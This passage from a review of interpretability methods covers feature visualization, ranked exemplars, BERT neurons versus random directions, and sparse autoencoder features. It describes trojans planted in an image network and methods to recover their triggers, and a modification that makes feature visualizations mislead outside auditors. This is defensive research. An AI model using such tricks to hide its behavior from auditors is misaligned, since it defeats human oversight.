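All the reference images helped a little, and synthetic images had no significant advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the paid participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63% without any reference images.

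This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people special causal insight, at least for this network and this method. It's weaker evidence about fine distinctions such as eyes versus faces, because a large square may cover both. Explanations also had little room to help, since the two researchers who designed the task barely did better.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) compared how InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs. If a synthetic cat image shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. The paper measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network,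 and their scores rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat image can therefore strongly activate the cat output even though most of the earlier layers process it very differently from a photograph of a cat.

They also showed that someone with access to a network could exploit this. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches between two behaviors. The altered unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor who relied on feature visualizations could not tell what the units do.

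Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a person knows the images that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activations, and wants to predict its activation *f(x)* for a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a new activation from a unit's two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because every method does at least this badly on some unit with exactly those extremes. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

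The theorem concerns worst cases, and ordinary units are evidently more regular than that, since people in the experiments did better than chance. But the reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most as well as to synthetic images, because someone who knows only a unit's extremes has to assume something about how it responds to the images in between.

Scientists already know roughly what some brain areas respond to, so synthetic images can be checked against that knowledge. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesized images for a model that predicts human brain activity. For an area that responds to faces, they got recognizable eyes, noses and mouths, and the best image raised the predicted activity about four times as much as the one face photograph they tried. For an area that responds to places, they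 got parallel lines, which they decline to interpret as scenes. Someone relying on those images alone would probably have misidentified what the area responds to.

### Triggers missing from the pool

Synthesis has a clearer advantage when the pool doesn't contain what a researcher needs to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with trojans, faults planted in a network so that a specific trigger produces a wrong output. They planted 12 in a ResNet-50. The trigger for some was a small picture pasted anywhere in a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". For others, it was a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, or an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada".

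Ranking photographs by the bullfrog output can't reveal the emoji if none of them contains it, just as daytime rollouts can't show a driving agent's mistakes at night. Forks do appear in ordinary photographs, but real cicadas might fill all the top places in a ranking by the cicada output. Casper and colleagues didn't test ranked exemplars, so their study doesn't show how often they would have revealed a trigger that was in the pool.

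In a test of nine synthesis methods, 1,000 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time on average. The version of feature visualization closest to Olah and colleagues' showed no convincing evidence of success, while a variant that generates the image with a small network was among the better methods. Images made to activate the wrong output helped people more than images made to activate the inner neurons that contributed to it. No method worked for the style triggers.

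*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which a new synthesis method beat the 49% record. The contest also included four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four. One was the new synthesis method. The other made no images and instead ranked words by how sensitive the network was to the concepts they named. Another team noticed that simply maximizing an output tended to produce strong, normal features of the class and hide the trigger. Ranked photographs could easily have the same problem.

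Synthesis can reveal some triggers that exemplars can't, but the tests made finding them easier than it would normally be. In the 2023 study, the researchers already knew which wrong output to investigate. Both entries that found all four secret triggers also compared the faulty network with a clean one, which someone looking for an unknown fault may not have. The style triggers remained undiscovered in 2024.

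### Images that activate a unit least

In Borowski's second experiment, people did better when they saw weakly activating images beside the strong ones, and three participants said the weak ones were important to their decisions. For example, if the strongest images all show striped animals and the weakest include animals without stripes, the feature is more likely to be responding to the stripes.

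Showing the least-activating images is useful only if the ranking distinguishes them from other images. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU step. After that step, many images can tie at zero, so there may be no meaningful set of least-activating images. Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem because they are rarely active.

The least-activating images are more informative for brain cells, since an image can suppress a neuron's activity. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. They ranked 1.2 million photographs using a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model, then used captions of the 15 most- and 15 least-activating photographs to describe what excites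 and suppresses each neuron. An image generator made new pictures from those descriptions, and the digital twin predicted the neurons' responses to them.

In V4, images meant to excite neurons pushed 96.1% of them above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images meant to suppress neurons pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In V1, the excitatory images worked about as well, but the suppressive images worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too coarse to describe the fine patterns involved.

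Making new pictures from a description tests it better than looking at the same exemplars again, because a description based on an irrelevant detail would often fail. But the same digital twin chose the photographs and scored the new pictures, so its errors about a neuron could affect both steps. The test also counts only responses near the two ends of the range, where people found Borowski's task easiest.

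## A BERT neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

The people who guessed which photographs activate a unit saw only pictures from ImageNet, so those experiments couldn't show whether the same unit would seem to mean something else on other pictures. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied this question for text. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded each sentence's embedding, the vector that BERT's final layer produces for it. The sentences came from four corpora: Wikipedia, a set of books, questions from Quora, and a question-answering benchmark. For each neuron, the researchers ranked the sentences in each corpus separately by activation and read the top ten.

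The top sentences for neuron 221, mentioned at the beginning, suggested songs in one corpus, historical events with dates in another, and something different from both in a third. Each set of sentences was clear enough to support a confident description.

Ten sentences from each of the four corpora make 40 out of 624,712, or about one in 15,600. A description may be accurate for those 40 without establishing what the neuron does on the other 99.99% of the sentences.

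### What the annotators found

One odd neuron could be bad luck, so the researchers had annotators look for patterns in many sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron. Others were the top sentences for a random direction, and the rest were simply ten random sentences. The annotators didn't know which kind they were reading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the numbers:

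| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number examined | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 neurons | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 directions | 82% |
| At random | 29 sets | 14% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, compared with the single pattern expected of a neuron with one consistent meaning.

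A random direction is a vector of random numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. A sentence's score is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its random number. The standard BERT model has 768 neurons in its final layer, so a typical random direction mixes a little of all of them, in proportions that BERT's training did not single out. Its cosine similarity with any one neuron's axis is around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, where 1 means that they point the same way.

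In the table, a pattern is 5.7 times as common in a neuron's top sentences as in random sentences (80% against 14%), so the annotators were mostly seeing real similarities. But a pattern is no more common for neurons than for random directions, so finding a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is almost no evidence that the neuron is special.

The result for random directions is the most damaging in the study because it casts doubt on the method itself, which produces convincing descriptions whether or not a direction corresponds to a unit in the network. The changing meaning of neuron 221 could be explained by the neuron being polysemantic, with each corpus bringing out a different one of its meanings. In that case, the neuron would still be worth studying, and the researcher would only need more examples.

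The samples were small, and Shi and colleagues point out that the study reports no confidence intervals. If each neuron and each direction counts as one observation, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 22 percentage points in favor of random directions to 19 points in favor of neurons. This is good evidence against a large advantage for neurons, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Neurons and random directions both differ from random sentences by far more than the small samples could explain.

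### How any direction can produce a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that the four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's embedding space, and the second is that sentences on similar topics lie close together within each region.

An invented example shows that these two facts are enough to produce the illusion. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. One corpus has a cluster of sentences about songs and a cluster about recipes, and another has clusters about battles and rivers. The first two columns of numbers give each cluster's activation on the two neurons. The last column gives its score along a direction that weights the neurons by 0.8 and 0.6.

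| Cluster | Corpus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | First | 4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Recipes | First | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Battles | Second | 3 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Rivers | Second | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |

Neuron 1 looks like a song neuron in the first corpus and a battle neuron in the second. Neuron 2 looks like a recipe neuron and then a river neuron. The mixture also gives songs and battles, so it would look just as convincing as neuron 1. Nearly any other direction would also have some cluster at its far end in each corpus. The direction only determines which cluster comes first, and the sentences share a topic because they belong to the same cluster.

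The example also shows why "songs" is poor even as a partial description of neuron 1. A sentence about a battle activates the neuron at 3 and a recipe activates it at only 1, although neither is about songs.

A locality score can check for this problem by measuring how close the top sentences are to one another in the embedding space. If they are much closer together than ordinary sentences from the same corpus, their shared theme may be a property of that neighborhood. Sentences that share a theme but are far apart are better evidence that the direction represents it, because proximity doesn't explain what they have in common.

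The third explanation is that annotators see patterns that aren't there, which the random sentences test directly. At least one annotator found a pattern in more than half of the random sets, so a person working alone could easily describe a pattern that doesn't exist. Requiring two annotators to agree removes most of these cases, but it doesn't protect against the other two causes, because everyone can see the theme in a real cluster.

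### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The reason "what does this neuron mean?" is hard to answer is partly that a direction can be related to a concept in several ways. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three:

- A *global* concept goes with higher activation wherever the sentences come from.
- A *dataset-level* concept goes with higher activation throughout one corpus, but not in others.
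- A *local* concept appears only in one part of the space, for example among the ten top sentences. Elsewhere, even in the same corpus, moving along the direction doesn't bring more of it.

All three would give ten sentences about songs as top exemplars. To tell them apart, one has to look at the whole range of activations, and then at other corpora.

A test based on single words does this without annotators. A token is monotonic along a direction if it becomes steadily more common as activation rises. Suppose someone sorts a corpus by a neuron's activation and cuts it into five equal groups. These invented percentages show how often two words might appear in each group:

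| Word | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "song" | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| "year" | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Here "song" is a local concept, since its frequency jumps in the highest fifth and shows no trend below that. The frequency of "year" rises from each fifth to the next, so "year" is at least a dataset-level concept. If its frequency also rises in the other corpora, there is reason to call it global. A list of the top ten sentences could easily contain only sentences about songs and not show that "year" becomes more frequent as activation increases over the rest of the neuron's range.

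The researchers found evidence that some global directions do exist in BERT, so a description of a direction may be accurate, but their results show that a person can't tell whether it is from the top ten examples alone. The word test can find a direction for "year" but would miss one for sarcasm or any other concept that has no characteristic words.

### The same question about image networks

Eight years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that random directions in image networks look as meaningful as neurons. They took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and found the test images that most activated individual units. For one unit, these images all had a rounded stroke at the bottom. When they replaced the units with random directions, the top images again had something in common, such as a loop at the lower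 left. They found the same with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and concluded that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole rather than to individual units.

They judged the images by eye and did not report how often a theme appeared. The BERT study is better designed because its annotators were blinded and it used random sentences as a control.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the claim with a stricter measure and got the opposite result. They used a large set of images in which people had labeled objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared those places with the ones that had a given label:

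$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that is both active and labeled}}{\text{area that is active or labeled}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is low if either specificity or sensitivity is low. The same formula works for whole examples. In the invented driving agent from the beginning, the neuron was active in four states, three states contained a stop sign, and two states had both. Five states had at least one of the two, so the stop-sign reading would have an IoU of 2/5, or 40%.

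Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 4%. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the network would classify images just as well if a later layer undid the rotation. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they rotated the layer only partway, the number fell further the more they rotated.

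The counting method could explain part of this drop. A mixture might respond to something coherent that nobody had labeled, or several mixtures might match the same concept, which would then be counted only once. Still, an 80% drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that any direction is as good as a neuron.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests of a direction. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a few top images look alike, which can happen even for a random direction if similar images lie close together. The IoU score also requires the direction to respond to the concept in the rest of the collection. The BERT annotators, like Szegedy and colleagues, saw only the top examples. Their 80% and 82% are therefore strong evidence about what can be learned from top examples, but much weaker evidence about whether neurons differ from random directions in other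 ways.

There is also reason to expect neurons to be special in some layers but not others. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) traces this difference to functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have values of 2 and −1. Swapping them and then applying ReLU gives 0 and 2, and so does applying ReLU and then swapping them. With a 45-degree rotation, the order matters. Rotating first gives 2.12 and 0.71, which ReLU doesn't change, while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives 1.41 and 1.41. A network with ReLU can therefore reorder or rescale its neurons without changing what it computes, but it can't freely mix them. Without such a function, later weights can undo any rotation, so nothing in the architecture favors one set of axes over another.

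Godfrey and colleagues checked this by repeating the rotation test on ResNet-50. In the ordinary network, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. The number didn't fall in a version trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no activation function at that point. Both networks without the function had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so removing it seems to make the neurons less interpretable rather than make random directions more interpretable.

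This probably explains part of the BERT result. The embeddings came from the output of the final layer, where BERT doesn't apply a function like ReLU. A neuron in the middle of a layer, just after such a function, might have beaten random directions in the same annotation task. However, Godfrey and colleagues studied only image networks, and the theory doesn't fully fit language models. BERT is a transformer, and each layer of a transformer takes a shared vector as input and adds to it. In theory, this vector's coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions, but Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* found that they are somewhat special in practice. The provisional explanation is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

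### Testing a description on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a second dataset as the remedy, and it would have been enough for neuron 221. Someone who had described the neuron from the song sentences and then ranked the sentences in a second corpus would have seen historical events and dropped the description.

Ranking each corpus separately avoids an error that merging them first can cause. In the invented example with two neurons, a merged ranking would put the songs, at 4, ahead of the battles, at 3. If there were at least ten sentences about songs, they would fill the whole list. The merged list would then lead to the same wrong conclusion as the first corpus did, but the conclusion would seem better supported because the pool is larger.

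The difference could matter in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote a particular next word. It draws its top prompts from The Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets. Each set of top prompts included at least two of those datasets, which the paper offers as evidence that the neurons behave consistently. This is some reassurance, but the two datasets could both be ordinary prose and leave out computer code, for example. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) collects strongly activating passages from chatbot conversations and web pages for neurons in three newer language models. It then counts each neuron's distinct concepts, so one description doesn't have to cover everything. However, it still starts only from passages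 that activate the neuron strongly.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, blame the illusion on this habit of checking a description only against strongly activating inputs. They give the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. These are the scores of four descriptions, in the terms used here:

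| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron can measure only specificity. "Animal" then scores as well as "pet", because the viewer never sees the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Measuring only sensitivity has the opposite fault, because "dog" and "cat" both get perfect scores.

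They turned this into two general checks on scoring methods. One randomly deletes half of the correct labels for a concept, and the other adds incorrect ones. A sound method should produce a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods they tested passed, including IoU and the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence. Methods that use only the top inputs failed, as did the common compromise of mixing top inputs with a few random ones.

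Scoring a description across the whole range of activations within one corpus exposes a local concept, because the description stops working below the top activations, but it can't expose a dataset-level concept, which by definition holds throughout that corpus. That requires a second dataset. Neuron 221's descriptions could have been of either kind, so both checks are needed. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring a description on data other than the data that suggested it, though new sentences from the same corpus would share that corpus's peculiarities.

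Shi and colleagues point out that even if a description fits every corpus, whether the model uses the direction is a separate causal question. Researchers also can't confirm a description by testing any fixed number of corpora. Four were enough to reject many descriptions in 2021, but a description that fits all four could fail on a fifth.

Random directions have become a standard comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used them to argue that SAE features improve on neurons. It found a clear advantage in early layers but very little in the final layer, which is also the layer Bolukbasi and colleagues examined in BERT. Two later papers made stricter comparisons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values get interpretability scores close to those of fully trained ones, and *Automated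 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure when the language model itself is random.

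## Sparse autoencoder features and the text that activates them

Researchers usually judge an SAE feature from a page that shows some of the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues made these pages for an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One feature activates on Arabic script. They acknowledge choosing it as an example partly because a program can check whether a character is Arabic. A feature for text about fantasy games would be much harder to check.

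### The page for an Arabic-script feature

| Part of the page | What it contains | What Bricken and colleagues found for this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top passages | The text with the highest activations | Arabic script |
| Lower bands | Random passages from weaker ranges of activation | Still Arabic at about half strength, mostly other text near zero |
| Histogram | How many tokens reach each level of activation | Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens at the lowest levels and 98% above a level of 5 |
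| Promoted tokens | The tokens the feature makes more likely to come next | Arabic characters and pieces of them |

Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times its usual share. The specificity of the Arabic interpretation is therefore 81% if any activation counts. Someone who read only the top passages would see activations where the specificity is 98% and would not learn that it falls to 25% at lower activations.

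To find the promoted tokens, Bricken and colleagues multiply the feature's direction *d* by the weights that come after it. Leaving out a normalization step, the calculation is

$$\text{token scores} = d\,W_{\text{out}}\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ carries the neurons' output forward, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns it into one score for each token the model can produce. SAE training uses the neurons' activations but not these later weights. So when a feature is active on Arabic text and also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, its effect on the scores is separate evidence for interpreting it as an Arabic feature.

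The researchers also changed the feature's activation to see whether the model uses the feature. Setting the activation to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a period. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the output fit the interpretation that the feature represents Arabic.

Most features don't correspond to a script that a program can recognize, so one of the researchers rated a broader sample of 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The rater scored each band separately against a single interpretation, so a feature with clear top passages but incoherent weaker ones would lose points. The median score for features was 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater couldn't even guess what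 the neuron represented. The difference is large, though it depends on one person's judgment.

A feature's top passages are only the strongest ones in the text that researchers searched. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a trained model to write text that activates a given direction, much as others synthesize images for a neuron. For 31% of the 512 features tested, the best of eight attempts activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. But for 11%, no attempt activated the feature at all, so this method can't replace searching real text.

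A page also describes a feature of one particular SAE, and a second SAE may not contain it. Bricken and colleagues trained another language model from a different random start and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that matter most to the model's predictions have no match in a second SAE trained on the same model. The cause is a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variation in the model's activations and that each SAE splits up differently. When the researchers removed this direction before training the SAEs, most of the top 50 features had a match in the second SAE.

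### What weak activations show

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. No program can reliably check whether a passage is about neuroscience, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well activating text fit a feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the researchers chose because they seemed easy to interpret.

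Text that strongly activated a feature fit the feature's description very well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure, such as trains, ferries and tunnels, was weakly active on repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

Weak activation may mark a related idea or less certainty that the concept is present. It may also come from a flaw in the SAE, or from a description that is slightly wrong in a way the strongest examples don't reveal. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because the largest ones affect the model most. They also note that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's copies much less accurate.

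This is a reasonable defense of the descriptions as accounts of what the features mostly do. But someone who wants to use a feature as a detector, for example to flag harmful requests, also needs to know what it misses. Ignoring weak activations makes the detector miss more, since some of them will be on relevant text.

### Relevant text that doesn't activate a feature

As with the pet neuron, activating examples can show specificity but not sensitivity, because they never include text that contains the concept but doesn't activate the feature.

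Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure and made only a basic check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a larger test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of ordinary text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of the four concepts. Passages about the bridge were too rare to use. Each of the other three features was inactive on all 128 tokens of most passages where its concept was present.

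For example, Claude had rated a passage about how scar tissue inhibits the growth of nerve fibers 10 out of 10, but the neuroscience feature did not activate anywhere in it. The feature for popular tourist attractions did not activate anywhere in a description of Angkor Wat.

Other features were often active on text that these features missed. One tended to be active very close to the word "brain". The SAE as a whole may therefore represent neuroscience better than the feature that researchers labeled "brain sciences". Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they give strong reason not to treat one feature as a complete detector of the concept in its label.

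It is hard to tell from this test whether the problem is with the feature or the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature pages, where a label described one feature as web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, but text written from a narrower description, about the Dart programming language, activated it very strongly. The first result alone would have made the feature look insensitive, when in fact the label was too broad.

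### Measuring sensitivity from the examples themselves

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using a description. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest available, and the other five are a sample that favors stronger activations.
2. Give these passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten new ones like them.
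3. Run the new passages through the original model and the SAE to see which ones activate the feature.
4. Divide the number that do by the number of new passages. If seven of ten activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.7.

When the researchers added an automatically written description in the second step, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

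They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens of text, and if at least 90% of those passages still activated it when cut down to the active token and the ten tokens on either side. Without the second requirement, a feature could fail because the short passages left out the context that activates it.

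Most of the remaining features did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the new passages. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Some of the 82 features may have scored low by chance, because ten passages give only a rough estimate. If each passage is an independent trial, a feature active on 70% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, and 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries. The 23 lowest scores are therefore much harder to explain by chance.

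The language model may have written bad imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed annotators several passages that activate a feature and one new text, without revealing where the new text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | How annotators rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Written to match the feature, but didn't activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Really did activate the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
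| Written to match a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated to the examples. This is good evidence that the low scores come from the features rather than from poor writing, at least for the very interpretable features in this check.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs gained more features. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid problems with scaling. Among SAEs with the same number of features, sensitivity was higher in those that allowed more features to be active at once.

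The filtering limits how far these results generalize. It removed rare features and probably favored simple ones that need little context. It also removed a larger share of features from wider SAEs, 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, and the test provides no evidence about the removed features. If they are less sensitive than the rest, sensitivity declines more steeply with width than reported.

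A related test is to rephrase text that activates a feature and check whether the feature still activates. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features active, so a competing feature can take the original one's place after rephrasing. Some features track exact wording or grammar, and these should sometimes turn off. A feature for misspellings should do so when a paraphrase corrects the spelling.

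### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is one fairly well understood cause of low sensitivity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature that is active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead. They call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's function.

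Training an SAE to use few active features can produce this result. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" has both properties, so the SAE must reconstruct the vector (1, 1).

An SAE with one feature for each property needs both features to rebuild the vector (1, 1), each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. But if the "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41. Both solutions are equally accurate, but training favors the second because it uses fewer features and less total activation. The "starts with S" feature then has to turn off for "short", because otherwise the SAE would add that direction twice.

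Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that was off whenever the specific one was present.

They tested whether the "short" feature in the real language model carried information about the first letter. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they took out only the part of the feature that pointed toward "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. These results are much stronger evidence that the feature carried this information than two lists of activating words would be.

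They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. Both patterns match what Tian and colleagues found for sensitivity. But the absorption tests covered only first letters, and nobody has shown how much of the general decline in sensitivity is due to absorption.

The Arabic feature has a gap that looks similar. It doesn't activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic feature activates in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues didn't run the tests needed to tell whether this is absorption.

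The test that Tian and colleagues use can also miss absorption. If "short" never appears in the examples for "starts with S", a language model imitating them will rarely use it. The new passages might then all activate the feature, giving it a sensitivity of 1 even though it doesn't activate on "short". The method is good at finding features that are unreliable on text similar to their examples, but less suited to finding a specific kind of input that is missing from those examples.

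Allowing more features to be active at once can make features more sensitive but less specific. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with many had the reverse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used synthetic data to show that there is a correct number of active features in between. With too few, the SAE mixes concepts that tend to occur together, and with too many it also learns mixtures. They estimate that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. In one of their tests, an SAE with mixed features reconstructed the data more accurately than one with the true features, so accurate reconstruction isn't a reliable sign that an SAE has found the right ones.

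Synthetic data is useful for testing SAE features because researchers know exactly when each true feature is present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic data with 16,384 known features and scores the specificity and sensitivity of each SAE feature against the known feature it matches best.

Another option is to match a concept to a group of features instead of a single one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this with concepts that people have labeled in photographs. Groups match better than single features when each added feature helps cover what the earlier ones missed. However, even an untrained SAE gets better matches as it gets larger, so a good match can come partly from having more features to choose from.

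### Finding the text that doesn't belong

People may be able to recognize what activates a feature even if they can't put it into words. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore propose calling a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, with no description required. A similar method, described in Anthropic's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the examples that activate a feature most strongly to predict which others will activate it.

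In Paulo and Belrose's main test, a person sees five short texts with some words highlighted and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can measure strong and weak activations separately. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model. A third of the features scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%.

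The task resembles the one that Borowski and colleagues used for photographs:

| | Photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the activating one of two | Pick the non-activating one of five |
| Correct by guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Activating examples tested | Near the maximum | All ten bands |
| Correct answers | 91–92% with nine strong and nine weak references | 64% overall, 78% in the highest bands |

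The raw percentages aren't comparable because guessing works better with two options. If people know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, the share they know is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

This gives about 84% for the photographs, 73% for the strongest text and 55% for text overall. The networks and reference examples also differ, so these figures don't show that image units are easier to understand than SAE features. People do better with strong activations in both tasks.

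In the harder image task, Zimmermann and colleagues tested photographs that produced weaker activations but kept those that produced the strongest as references. Paulo and Belrose instead show weakly activating examples alongside other weakly activating examples. A feature could therefore score well in every activation band even if it meant one thing at high activation and another at low activation.

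They tested this possibility separately, using sets of five texts that all activated the feature but included one from a different band. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did the task instead of people. It found a weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. When one strong example was placed among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time. The first result means that strong and weak examples often differ recognizably, although the difference could be in degree rather than meaning.

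The odd text in the main test is also fairly easy to spot, because it activates some other feature and usually has nothing to do with the one under study. If four texts mention bridges and the fifth is a recipe, a person can pick out the recipe without knowing whether the feature responds to all bridges or only the Golden Gate. The test would be much harder if the odd text were about a different famous bridge.

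For the same reason, the test barely measures sensitivity. If the odd text were the passage about nerve fibers, people would probably fail to pick it out, and the feature's score would fall. But relevant text that doesn't activate the feature is a tiny fraction of all text, so random sampling will rarely select it. A feature can therefore be interpretable by this definition even if it fails to activate on much of the relevant text.

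### The situations a summary leaves out

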